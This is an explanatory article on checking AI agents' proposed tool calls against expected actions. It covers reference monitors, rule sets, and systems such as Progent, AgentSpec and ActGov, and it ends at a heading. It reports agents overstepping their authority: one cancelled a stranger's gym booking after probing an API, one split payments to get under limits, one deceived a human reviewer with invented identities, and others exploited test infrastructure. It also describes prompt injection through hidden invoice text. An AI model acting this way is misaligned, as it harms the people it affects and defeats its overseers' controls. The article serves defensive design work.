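# Checking an AI agent's proposed actions against the actions expected of it

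## How an agent acts, and where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, chooses and carries out operations through software tools to complete a task. The tools are ordinary functions that read a file, query a database, send an email or move money. Six national cyber security agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published joint guidance on such systems in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, as the guidance is titled, describes agents as different from earlier language-model systems because they act autonomously, pursue goals and make long-term plans, often toward objectives that nobody has fully specified.

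An action check is a component outside the agent that examines each operation the agent proposes before it runs and decides whether it is one of those expected for the task. This approach is appealing because a model's reasoning is hard to inspect, while the operation it requests is a short record with a name and some values. Designers of secure operating systems worked out the basic requirements for this kind of check in the early 1970s.

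### The agent loop and the tool call

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, often called a harness, assembles a text containing the user's request, some standing instructions, a description of each available tool and a history of the steps so far. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool from this text. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes the text back to the model. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit.

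Take a company with 50 known suppliers and an accounts-payable agent, which is to say an agent that pays the company's bills. It has one tool for reading invoices and another for sending payments. Most of its work is dull: it reads an invoice, finds the supplier's account and pays the amount due. One morning the model produces this:

```
{
  "tool": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Northgate Packaging",
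    "account": "ending 7731",
    "amount": 48000,
    "currency": "USD"
  }
}
```

This is a tool call, the agent's request for one operation, which gives a tool's name and its arguments. Northgate is one of the 50 suppliers, but the company has never sent money to that account. The call is still only text. The model has no connection to the bank, and nothing happens until the harness passes the call to the payment tool. A proposed action is a tool call that the model has issued but the harness has not yet executed.

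If a chatbot gives the wrong account number, a person can notice the mistake and ignore it. A payment has a side effect, meaning it changes something outside the conversation, and a correction in the next message does not bring the money back. Reading an invoice changes nothing at the bank, but it carries some risk because the invoice's contents go into the model's input.

Reading the agent's closing message is not enough to check its tool calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct final answer does not show whether the calls behind it were justified. The accounts-payable agent might accurately report that it has processed every invoice in the folder, even though one of the payments went to a thief.

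### How a payment nobody expected comes about

One possible cause is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent in material it reads. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* describes a hidden prompt in a web page's script that could lead a visiting agent to reveal its user's personal data. (OpenClaw is a popular personal agent program.) The attack works because the harness puts the user's request and the outside material into the same text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. In Northgate's case, the planted text might be white type on the white background of an invoice, with new bank details and an instruction to pay at once.

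The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related hypothetical scenario in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow. The attacker inherits the agent's broad access to the financial systems and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate afterwards because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity. The scenario shows why a permission attached to the agent's identity is weak evidence that a particular payment is legitimate.

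The agent may also make a mistake. It can take an account number from the wrong row, drop a decimal point so that 480.00 becomes 48,000, or fill a gap in its information with something plausible. An error of this general kind seems to have caused the February 2026 incident involving Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent. The details are somewhat uncertain because the reports come from the crypto and finance trade press, and the explanation of the cause comes only from the developer.

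According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the developer Nick Pash gave the agent a wallet holding 50,000 dollars in cryptocurrency and the task of turning it into a million dollars. Strangers then created a token with the agent's name and directed the fees to its wallet. When a user of the social network X wrote to the agent about an uncle with tetanus, it sent him all of its tokens, about 52 million. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the transfer was worth roughly 250,000 dollars at the time and was 1,000 times the intended number, which would make the intended gift about 52,000 tokens.

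In Pash's account, as SolanaFloor relayed it, the agent crashed because a tool name exceeded a character limit. When he restarted it, it still had its long-term notes on disk but had lost the conversational context, including its wallet balance and the origin of the 52 million tokens. A check that read the balance from the wallet itself could have compared the transfer with it. The causes can also combine. Here a stranger's message prompted the gift, and the error apparently determined its size.

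Finally, an agent can overreach by taking an unauthorised step to get the task done. Suppose the task is to clear every overdue invoice by Friday. The bank rejects a payment to Northgate's usual account, so the agent finds another account number in old correspondence and pays that one. No attacker was involved, and the agent misread nothing. The six agencies class such shortcuts as specification gaming. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots.

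According to a commentary in SC Media, Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety-evaluation runs of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The runs were deliberate stress tests, so they don't show how often agents take unauthorised actions in ordinary office work.

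Northgate may also really have changed its bank. The tool call could be identical in all of these cases. This helps in one way, because the check can find that an account is missing from the supplier records without determining whether an attacker, a mistake or an overreaching agent supplied it. It is also the main difficulty, because the call alone can't show that an honest payment is legitimate.

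### Between the model and the tool

The natural place for the check is after the model has produced a complete tool call and before the harness runs it. An earlier check would have only text to inspect, which may not lead to an action, and a check after the call runs would be too late to stop, for example, a payment.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a gatekeeper in this position needs. Anderson wrote it with a panel of specialists for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access, who is already past the outer defences. An agent with a working payment tool is in much the same situation as that user.

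The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson attached three conditions:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter it can also switch off its protection.
- It must run on every reference. If the designers exempt some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions.
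- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works correctly in all cases.

His example of a system that broke them was GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so some memory references went unchecked. The operating system could not itself count as the monitor, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Several penetration exercises against it had also succeeded.

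A gym-booking case from August 2026 has the same gap. A man in Melbourne asked his agent, which used OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude, to book him into a popular class, and SC Media reported that the agent found it could reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed. Later he was fourth on a waitlist and asked if he could move up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent replied that the booking interface had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved the man up to third. When he asked the agent to put the other person back, it said it had "no way to restore them".

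Men's Fitness, which is not a specialist source, described the flaw more precisely. It reported that the software checked permission when someone made a booking or joined a waitlist, but apparently not when someone cancelled. If so, the gym had a monitor of sorts, but it did not cover cancellations. The public accounts rely on a single ABC News report and largely on the agent's own messages. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nevertheless published a notice the next day, stressing that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

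The gym could have fixed the flaw on its server. The user couldn't, but a check between the agent and the booking interface could have held any cancellation of a place that wasn't his. The check would have had to cover every route to the interface, because an agent that can write its own web requests can bypass a check attached only to the class-booking tool. For the accounts-payable agent, this means that only the check should have the bank credentials, so that every payment has to go through it.

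Tampering calls for a similar separation. The check should run as its own program, with its rules and supplier list stored where none of the agent's tools can write. The risk is real. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) includes OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's own testing infrastructure before they broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. The check is easy to keep small when the rule is simple, since comparing an account number with a table of 50 suppliers takes a few lines of code. It is much harder to keep small if it is itself a language model.

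Anderson's conditions apply to agents better than his list does. The monitor he described looks up a user, an object and a type of access, such as read, write or execute. The accounts-payable agent has permission to execute send_payment because its job is to pay suppliers, so that lookup would allow the 48,000-dollar payment. A useful check also has to examine the arguments and whether the payment makes sense for the task.

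### What the six agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a central decision point, similar to a reference monitor, to verify authorisation for each request while the agent runs. They warn against evaluating permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

They recommend anomaly detection at runtime, using either rules or a baseline of past behaviour, to trigger alerts or pauses. Whether the system sends an alert or pauses matters a lot for payments, because a pause before execution stops the money from leaving, while a company alerted after the transfer has to try to recover it.

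They also recommend fail-safe defaults, meaning that in uncertain situations the agent should stop and escalate to a human reviewer. The check should also fail safe, so if it crashes or the supplier database doesn't respond, the payment waits. As a result, some honest suppliers get paid late.

For output validation, the agencies advise operators to confirm critical facts against several sources and to have redundant agents cross-check one another's outputs. For the Northgate payment, an operator could compare the account number with the supplier record, then call Northgate on the number already on file rather than the one printed on the invoice. Operators should also validate what tools return, because a tool's response can carry malicious instructions into the model.

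The agencies give no error rates for any of these measures and concede that many methods for evaluating agent security are still evolving. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. A company that lets an agent send 48,000 dollars unattended is not following that advice. The recommendations rely heavily on words like "unusual" and "uncertain", whose meaning depends on the firm. A payment to a new account is unusual at a firm that has paid the same 50 suppliers for years but routine at one that takes on new suppliers every week, so each firm must decide what it expects of its agent before a check can apply the advice.

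## What makes an action expected

Once a firm has decided what it expects of its agent, it has to put that decision in a form that software can test. The simplest form is a set. Let A stand for every tool call the agent could issue, counting each combination of argument values as a separate call. The expected action set, E, is the part of A that counts as expected for a particular task, in a particular state, after a particular history:

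```
E(task, state, history) ⊆ A

allow a proposed action   if it is in E(task, state, history)
stop it                   otherwise
```

The check tests whether a proposed action is in the set of expected actions. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) sets up its check the same way. The tools' interfaces determine what the agent can do, and a policy narrows this for the task by ruling out whole tools, single operations or particular argument values.

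The task is what someone has asked the agent to do. The state is the relevant facts outside the conversation, such as the supplier table and the list of unpaid invoices. The history is the calls the agent has made during this task and the results they returned. The company's payments over the past few years are evidence about what is normal. They are separate from the history and are better called the "payment record".

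Changing any one input can move the same call into or out of the expected set, E. *Sapien* is a system for checking agents' tool calls, developed largely at Google. Its paper (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called send_money. Calling it is appropriate when the user wants to refund someone who sent money last week, but it is theft when the user wants a summary of an inbox. For the other two inputs, suppose the task is to pay Northgate's open invoice for 48,000 dollars, and the supplier table lists an account ending 2210. A payment of that amount to the account is in E. It leaves E if someone cancels the invoice, which changes the state. It also leaves E once the agent has made the payment, because an identical second call would pay the bill twice.

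E can also grow during a task. In the refund example, nobody can name the recipient or the amount until the agent reads the list of transactions. At the start, E contains only the call that reads the list. Afterwards, it also contains a payment to a sender on the list, for the amount that person sent.

### Lists, ranges and scores

Designers describe E, the set of expected actions, with conditions on the arguments of calls, because even a single payment tool with amounts in cents allows too many calls to list.

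A payee is usually expected if it is on a list. The accounts-payable agent's list has an entry for each of its 50 suppliers, and each entry should pair the supplier's name with its account. If the check looks up names and accounts separately, it accepts 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations, of which 2,450 would send one supplier's money to another. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) builds a list from an agent's earlier legitimate runs. Each entry records a tool, an argument and a value, which shows that the agent has used an account before but not whose account it was.

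The condition on an amount is usually a range. If the purchase order was for 47,500 dollars and the supplier may add up to 2 percent for freight, the range is 47,500 to 48,450, so 48,000 passes and 480,000 does not. A condition can also limit how often something happens. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, counts an email with two recipient entries as two sends, even if both entries give the same address.

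Some expectations have no exact limit, such as a firm's sense that a payment is too large for a supplier. In these cases, the check can compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose Northgate's past invoices average 40,000 dollars, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 5,000. If the score is the number of standard deviations from the average, an invoice for 48,000 dollars scores 1.6 and one for 60,000 scores 4. With a threshold of 3, the check accepts anything from 25,000 to 55,000 dollars. The result is an ordinary range, and someone still has to choose the threshold that sets it.

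One version of Sequeira and Iqbal's system estimates the probability that a call is malicious. It allows calls below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above, and examines the rest further. These cut-offs divide the scale into thirds, so they don't reflect how much a wrong decision would harm a particular firm.

A check can also easily define E too narrowly. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) constructs test tasks in which every argument must come from the user's instruction or an earlier tool's output, and every step must be necessary to complete the task. This strict standard suits a test, which needs a clear right answer, but a check that enforced it would stop the accounts-payable agent from looking up the purchase order, because the payment would go through without the lookup.

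Tsai and Bagdasarian had a similar problem with their prototype, which blocked steps the task did not strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it. Their rather basic agent could not make progress without those steps. E therefore has to include reasonable ways of doing the job, and what is reasonable is partly a judgement. Tiffany and colleagues concede that generally no policy admits only the appropriate sequences of calls.

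### Well formed, permitted, expected and correct

Words like "valid" and "authorised" blur four different properties of a payment.

| Property | What it means | A payment that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The call fits the tool's schema, which is the description of the arguments it accepts | The amount is "about 48k" instead of a number |
| Permitted | The agent's credential allows the call | The amount is 48,000 dollars and the credential's limit is 25,000 |
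| Expected | The call belongs to this task, in the current state and after the steps so far | The agent has already paid this invoice |
| Correct | The call achieves what the user wanted | The user meant the April invoice but asked for March's |

A badly formed call may still be an attempt at a legitimate payment. *Agenra*'s monitor rejects calls with malformed resources or undeclared arguments, which is sensible because the check can't compare a call with E unless the call's effect is clear. But fitting the schema is no evidence that a call is legitimate. For example, the 48,000-dollar call to the account ending 7731 fits it exactly.

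An agent can lack permission to make a payment that is expected of it. If Northgate is owed 48,000 dollars and the agent's credential limits each payment to 25,000, the agent should ask someone with a higher limit. It might instead split the bill into two payments of 24,000. The credential allows each payment, but together they defeat the purpose of the limit.

The opposite case, a permitted payment that nobody expected, is the main reason to have an action check. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, draws this distinction: "A runtime credential is not task authority." The accounts-payable agent's credential has to cover all 50 suppliers, though today's task may concern only one.

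Whether an action is expected is separate from whether it is correct. If the clerk asks for the March invoice to be paid when she means April's, paying March's is expected but isn't what she wanted. Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for their own system, because a user's mistaken request still defines the task. Conversely, suppose Northgate really has moved its account, and the agent pays the new one based on an unconfirmed email. The supplier gets its money and the clerk is satisfied, but the payment was still unexpected, because the agent would have done the same with a thief's email.

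Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured a closely related gap, between finishing a task and staying within what the user authorised. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents and variations on them, and ran four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. For each task, they decided in advance what counted as completion and which actions fell outside the request. A language model then judged separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had gone beyond the request. A human reviewer agreed with nearly all of the model's decisions in a sample of 100 runs.

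The agents finished without overstepping in 74.6 percent of runs. In 17.6 percent they finished and overstepped, in 1.5 percent they overstepped without finishing, and in 6.3 percent they did neither. In one finished run, the user asked the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent posted sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the right fix.

Of the 6,327 runs that finished, 1,209 (about one in five) included an overstep, so finishing a job is poor evidence that the agent took only authorised actions. The tasks came from known failures, so these figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary office work. They may also be too low for the tasks themselves, because the judge looked only for the actions on each task's list.

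### Where a value came from

A payment can serve the user's task and still include a detail chosen by someone with no right to choose it. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) imagine a cooking assistant whose user has asked it to order ingredients for dinner. The recipe page contains an instruction to use the payment method ending in 9876. The purchase serves the user's goal, but only the user should choose the payment method, so they count it as a violation.

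The formal definition doesn't reliably catch this case. It requires every secure action to serve the user's objective, then adds a condition on sources. That condition allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source as long as the action serves the objective, so it never blocks an action that meets the first requirement. The exception is useful because a user who says "follow this recipe" wants the agent to use the recipe's oven temperature, even though a stranger wrote it.

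One way around the problem is to attach the condition to each argument, based on its provenance, the record of where its value came from. For send_payment, the amount might be allowed to come from an invoice, while the account would have to come from the supplier table. The oven temperature could then come from the recipe, but the payment method could not. The strict standard in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* would not be enough, because it accepts values from any earlier tool's output, so the account ending 7731 would pass if the agent had read it in a forged invoice.

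### A renewal, a tax bill and an ambiguous request

Even a precise definition leaves open who or what determines which actions belong in E. The operator (the organisation that deploys the agent) has rules, the user has made a request, and the payment record shows what has usually happened. These sources often agree, as they do for a routine invoice from a familiar supplier.

In a harder case from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but the guide places the renewal outside the task because signing a contract has legal consequences. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because its rules didn't cover renewals, but an agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and try to pay.

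*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a more drastic example of the same error, in which a coding agent told to fix a full disk deletes the production database. The deletion addresses the storage problem, but nobody would read the instruction as allowing it. The renewal is harder to judge because it would help. A user who said "keep the invoices moving this week" might be pleased with it. If the company has renewed every October at the same price, the renewal also fits the payment record. Only the operator's rule against new commitments puts it outside E.

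The tool call may not show the commitment. If renewal has its own tool, the operator can leave that tool out of E. But if an ordinary payment to the vendor renews the contract automatically, the call looks like any other payment, so the check can detect the renewal only if the state includes the contract terms.

The opposite disagreement arises when people expect a payment unlike any in the record. Suppose the finance director asks the agent to pay a one-off tax settlement of 310,000 dollars and supplies the tax office's account number, and the company's rules let her approve tax payments. The operator and the user both expect the payment, but the record contains nothing like it, so almost any score that measures distance from past payments will be high. Sequeira and Iqbal recognise the general problem that users ask for legitimate things an agent has never done before. The score correctly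 measures how unusual the payment is, but a company can authorise unusual payments.

The request "pay the bill" leaves the user's own expectation unclear. Suppose a manager types it when three invoices are open: Northgate's for $48,000, the electricity company's for $2,900 and a courier's for $310. Each reading of the request gives a different set of expected actions, and a check can combine these sets mechanically in two ways. The union accepts any payment that fits at least one reading, so the agent can pay all three bills unless the check removes the other two from E after the first payment. The intersection accepts only actions that fit every reading, so the agent can read the invoices but can't pay any of them.

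Tiffany and colleagues expect vague prompts to produce wide policies, roughly equivalent to the union. Sequeira and Iqbal put ambiguous requests outside the scope of their defence and give this phrase as the example. The operator's rules don't determine which supplier the manager meant if all three are approved. The record might point to the electricity company, because the firm pays it on this date every month, even though the manager meant Northgate.

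Asking the manager would resolve it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of the other runs. The association remained after adjusting for model, harness, effort and domain, but asking may not have caused the lower rate, since agents may ask more readily on some tasks than on others. The simulated user also always replied and refused any out-of-scope action the agent proposed, which a busy manager may not always do.

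### Whose expectation counts

With the facts assumed above, the payments compare as follows.

| Proposed payment | Operator's rules | User's request | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | Unexpected, as a new commitment | Arguably expected | Expected, as it recurs every year |
| One-off tax settlement | Expected, with the director's approval | Expected | Unexpected |
| Electricity bill, after "pay the bill" | Expected | Unclear | Expected |
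| Northgate invoice, to the account ending 7731 | Expected, if the rules name suppliers but not accounts | Expected, if the user only said to pay the invoice | Unexpected |

One answer is to expect only actions that both the operator and the user permit. Under *Agenra*'s rules, an action must satisfy both the user's permissions and a separate ceiling set for the application. If the user permits two emails and the application permits one, the monitor rejects the second. *ActGov* (2026) similarly lets a call run only if it lies within the task's permissions and breaks no security rule. E is then the intersection of what the two parties allow, so either party can narrow it but cannot widen it without the other's agreement. However, an outdated rule on either side stops legitimate work. For example, an outdated 50,000-dollar ceiling would block the tax settlement.

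The operator needs a veto over users' requests because a request may be clear and genuine but still out of bounds. Siu and colleagues describe a customer who tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain a confidential pricing algorithm. The operator's rule should prevail there, although an internal auditor might properly make the same request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. This framework governs the model's own behaviour, so an outside check would still need to apply its own order of authority.

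The payment record has no authority of this kind, because making last month's payments did not mean consenting to next month's. The record is still useful as evidence, particularly when neither the rules nor the request covers the matter, as with Northgate's account.

English banking law makes a similar distinction. In 2018 criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband into having Barclays transfer £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). Unless the contract provides otherwise, a bank must promptly carry out its customer's own clear instruction and need not consider whether the payment is wise.

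The rule is different when someone acting for the customer gives the instruction. Authority to make payments on a customer's behalf doesn't include authority to defraud her, so a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has to check with the customer before it pays.

The judgment's reasoning fits the accounts-payable agent quite well, even though the case wasn't about software, because the agent proposes every payment on someone else's behalf. The strangeness of the tax settlement is a good reason to ask the finance director whether she ordered it, but not to overrule her. Her answer would establish only what she wants, as Mrs Philipp's answers did when Barclays telephoned her before each transfer and she confirmed both.

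Inside a company, the user usually acts for someone else too. A clerk who can request payments has no authority to pay whomever she likes, so the operator's rules have to limit her requests as well as the agent's proposals. At Northgate, the clerk's word may not be enough to add the account ending 7731 to E. Someone with authority over the supplier table has to confirm the change.

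## Expected actions written as rules

An operator can write its part of E, the set of expected actions, as rules in advance and have ordinary software test each proposed action against them. For the accounts-payable agent, the rules might list the suppliers and their accounts, cap the amounts, and require the agent to read an invoice before paying it. The tests run in layers because some make sense only after others have passed.

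### From the schema to the order of calls

Schema validation comes first, because a check can't compare an amount written as "about 48k" with a limit. The schema should also include bounds that may seem too obvious to write down. If it accepts negative amounts, a payment of −20,000 dollars lowers the day's running total and allows more payments under a daily cap.

The tool allowlist comes next and names the tools this agent may use. The company's software might include an add_supplier tool for the finance staff. The operator leaves that tool off the list because an agent with access to it could add the account ending 7731 to the supplier table and then pay it.

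To enforce a limit on a single argument, the check needs only the call and a number or table to compare it with. For a limit on accumulated state, such as the total paid today, it also has to store that state itself, because a total kept in the agent's conversation disappears when a new session starts. The check has to add each payment to the total when it allows the payment, not when the bank confirms it. Otherwise, two payments proposed at the same moment could each fit under the cap but together exceed it.

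The last layer covers the order of calls. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent must verify a customer's identity, validate the account, get the transaction approved and then execute the transfer. If the agent skips the approval, the transfer request can still look valid on its own. The proposed control compares each request with the steps completed so far and limits how often a step may run. When it rejects a request, it names the missing step so that the agent can complete it. American Express presents this as a design pattern, but gives no results and does not say that it uses the pattern in production.

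A rule that requires one step before another should check the result of the first step as well as its completion. Otherwise the agent could look up a purchase order, find that it was for $4,750, and still pay $47,500 without breaking the rule.

### A rule set for the accounts-payable agent

The rules below require the payment tool to take a fifth argument, the invoice number. Without it, the check can't match each payment to its bill.

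```
SUPPLIERS     = 50 (payee, account) pairs
ALLOWED_TOOLS = read_invoice, look_up_order, send_payment
PAYMENT_LIMIT = 10,000
DAILY_CAP     = 25,000
paid_today    = 0 at the start of each day

check(call, history):

  # schema: amount is a number above 0, currency is "USD", etc.
  if call does not fit its tool's schema      -> stop

  # tool allowlist
  if call.tool is not in ALLOWED_TOOLS        -> stop
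  if call.tool is not send_payment            -> allow

  # single arguments
  if (payee, account) is not in SUPPLIERS     -> stop
  if amount > PAYMENT_LIMIT                   -> stop

  # accumulated state
  if amount > owed(payee, invoice)            -> stop
  if paid_today + amount > DAILY_CAP          -> stop

  # order of calls
  if history lacks read_invoice(invoice)      -> stop
  if history lacks look_up_order(invoice)     -> stop
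  if amount > order_total(invoice) + 2%       -> stop

  paid_today = paid_today + amount
  allow
```

The function `owed` looks up what the company still owes that supplier on that invoice. It returns zero if the invoice is paid, cancelled or from another supplier. The function `order_total` looks up the matching purchase order, and the extra 2 percent leaves room for freight.

The courier's 310-dollar bill passes every rule if the agent has read the invoice and looked up a matching order. The 48,000-dollar payment to the account ending 7731 fails the check against the supplier table. If the agent tries again with Northgate's listed account, ending 2210, the payment passes that check but fails the next one because it exceeds 10,000 dollars. Northgate's invoices average 40,000 dollars, so this limit would block nearly all of them, and a company that set it so low would need staff to approve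 those payments.

Suppose the agent reacts to the second rejection by splitting the bill for the 47,500-dollar purchase order into five payments of 9,500 dollars. Each payment uses the right account and is for an open invoice.

| Payment of 9,500 | Total with the payment limit alone | Result with the daily cap added |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9,500 | Allowed, total 9,500 |
| Second | 19,000 | Allowed, total 19,000 |
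| Third | 28,500 | Stopped, since 28,500 exceeds 25,000 |
| Fourth | 38,000 | Stopped for the same reason |
| Fifth | 47,500 | Stopped for the same reason |

The payment limit alone would allow all five payments. The daily cap blocks the third, but the total resets at midnight, so the agent could send two more the next day and the last the day after. The company could require one payment per invoice, which would prevent the split but also block any instalments it had agreed with a supplier. The cap is still worth having because it limits the damage when another rule fails. A thief who got a false account into the supplier table could take at most 25,000 dollars a day.

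### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce all of these rules by checking the agent's calls and stopping any that would break one. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies can be enforced this way. The monitors he studied use only the steps a program has taken so far, and they halt the program when it violates a policy. They cannot use information about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different input.

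This puts three requirements on the policy. It has to judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. A violation has to be final, because the program might end before it repairs the damage. And every violation has to show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these requirements are called safety properties, which means roughly that some identifiable bad event never happens. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

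The limits, caps and prerequisites above are all safety properties, since each violation happens at a particular call. "Pay every invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could always pay an outstanding invoice later, so the monitor can never declare a violation. A deadline would let the monitor declare one, but halting the agent when the deadline passes does not pay the supplier. "Every payment has a ledger entry" is not a safety property either, because a run that makes a payment first breaks the rule only until the agent adds the entry. The company can avoid this by requiring the entry before the payment.

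Rules about information flow are the most important ones for agents that a monitor can't enforce. For example, the company would like a rule that hidden text in an invoice never influences a payment. A monitor watching a single run can't tell whether the text influenced the payment, because that depends on what the agent would have done without it.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider gives the example of forbidding a program to send messages after it has read a file. His monitor permits everything until the program first reads a file, then switches to a second state that forbids sending. This keeps the file's contents from leaking through messages, but it also blocks harmless messages. The equivalent rule for the accounts-payable agent would forbid payments after it has read anything from outside the company, so it could never pay an invoice it had read.

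Schneider's result also implies that monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so the company can write and test the layers separately. Adding a rule never weakens the others, though it may stop more legitimate payments.

### Progent, AgentSpec and ActGov

Researchers have built general systems for writing and running such rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions. One rule might allow send_payment when the account ends in 2210 and the amount is at most 10,000. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule is blocked. When a call is blocked, the agent by default gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

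Progent's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call, so a rule can't depend on the day's total, but the policy can change during a task. After two payments of 9,500 dollars, an update could lower the amount limit to 6,000, the amount left under the daily cap. A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes the updates. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. If it would, the update needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

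Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents doing simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In these tests, the system automatically approved every proposed expansion to simulate a careless user. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by hand reduced the attack success rate there to zero.

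Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, divide each rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In their example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent has to ask the user before sending money to anyone outside the family. A programmer writes the function is_to_family_member. Such functions can examine the run so far, for example to add up earlier payments. AgentSpec lets an action go ahead if it triggers no rule, whereas Progent blocks any action that no rule allows. If the operator forgets a rule, AgentSpec may let a harmful action through, while Progent stops legitimate work.

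Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused some and proposed to run a program for 422, and the rules caught 333 of those programs. In two categories, with 58 programs in total, the rules caught nothing because the agent's code didn't contain the flaw it had been asked for. In the other 23 categories, the rules caught 91 percent. The researchers inspected the 333 programs caught, judged 58 of them harmless, and let those run.

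In tests with a robot agent, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. A driving agent obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. Evaluating the rules took less than 3 milliseconds on average. But the researchers wrote the rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle dangers that nobody has described.

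*ActGov* first converts a call and its context into a fixed set of fields, each with a small number of possible values. The fields record, for example, whether the task permits the tool, where an argument came from and whether an approval is still outstanding. Software fills in some fields directly, and a language model fills in those that require reading text. Fixed rules then decide whether the call may run. Hidden text can't change the rules, but the model that fills in the fields can still make mistakes. If hidden text caused it to record that an account number came from the user, the rules would give the wrong answer.

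The *ActGov* experiments compared the system with Progent using the newer model DeepSeek-v4-pro. They also used AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which the agent must follow some third-party instructions and ignore others.

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% |
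| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Progent completed more tasks than ActGov on AgentDojo and far fewer on AgentDyn. The comparison is somewhat biased towards ActGov, because its developers refined its rules on half of the attack cases in each benchmark and then tested them on the other half. The newer model resisted most attacks without any defence, so the rules had far fewer attacks to prevent than with GPT-4o. They still reduced the number of tasks completed.

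### A rule that reads text instead of an amount

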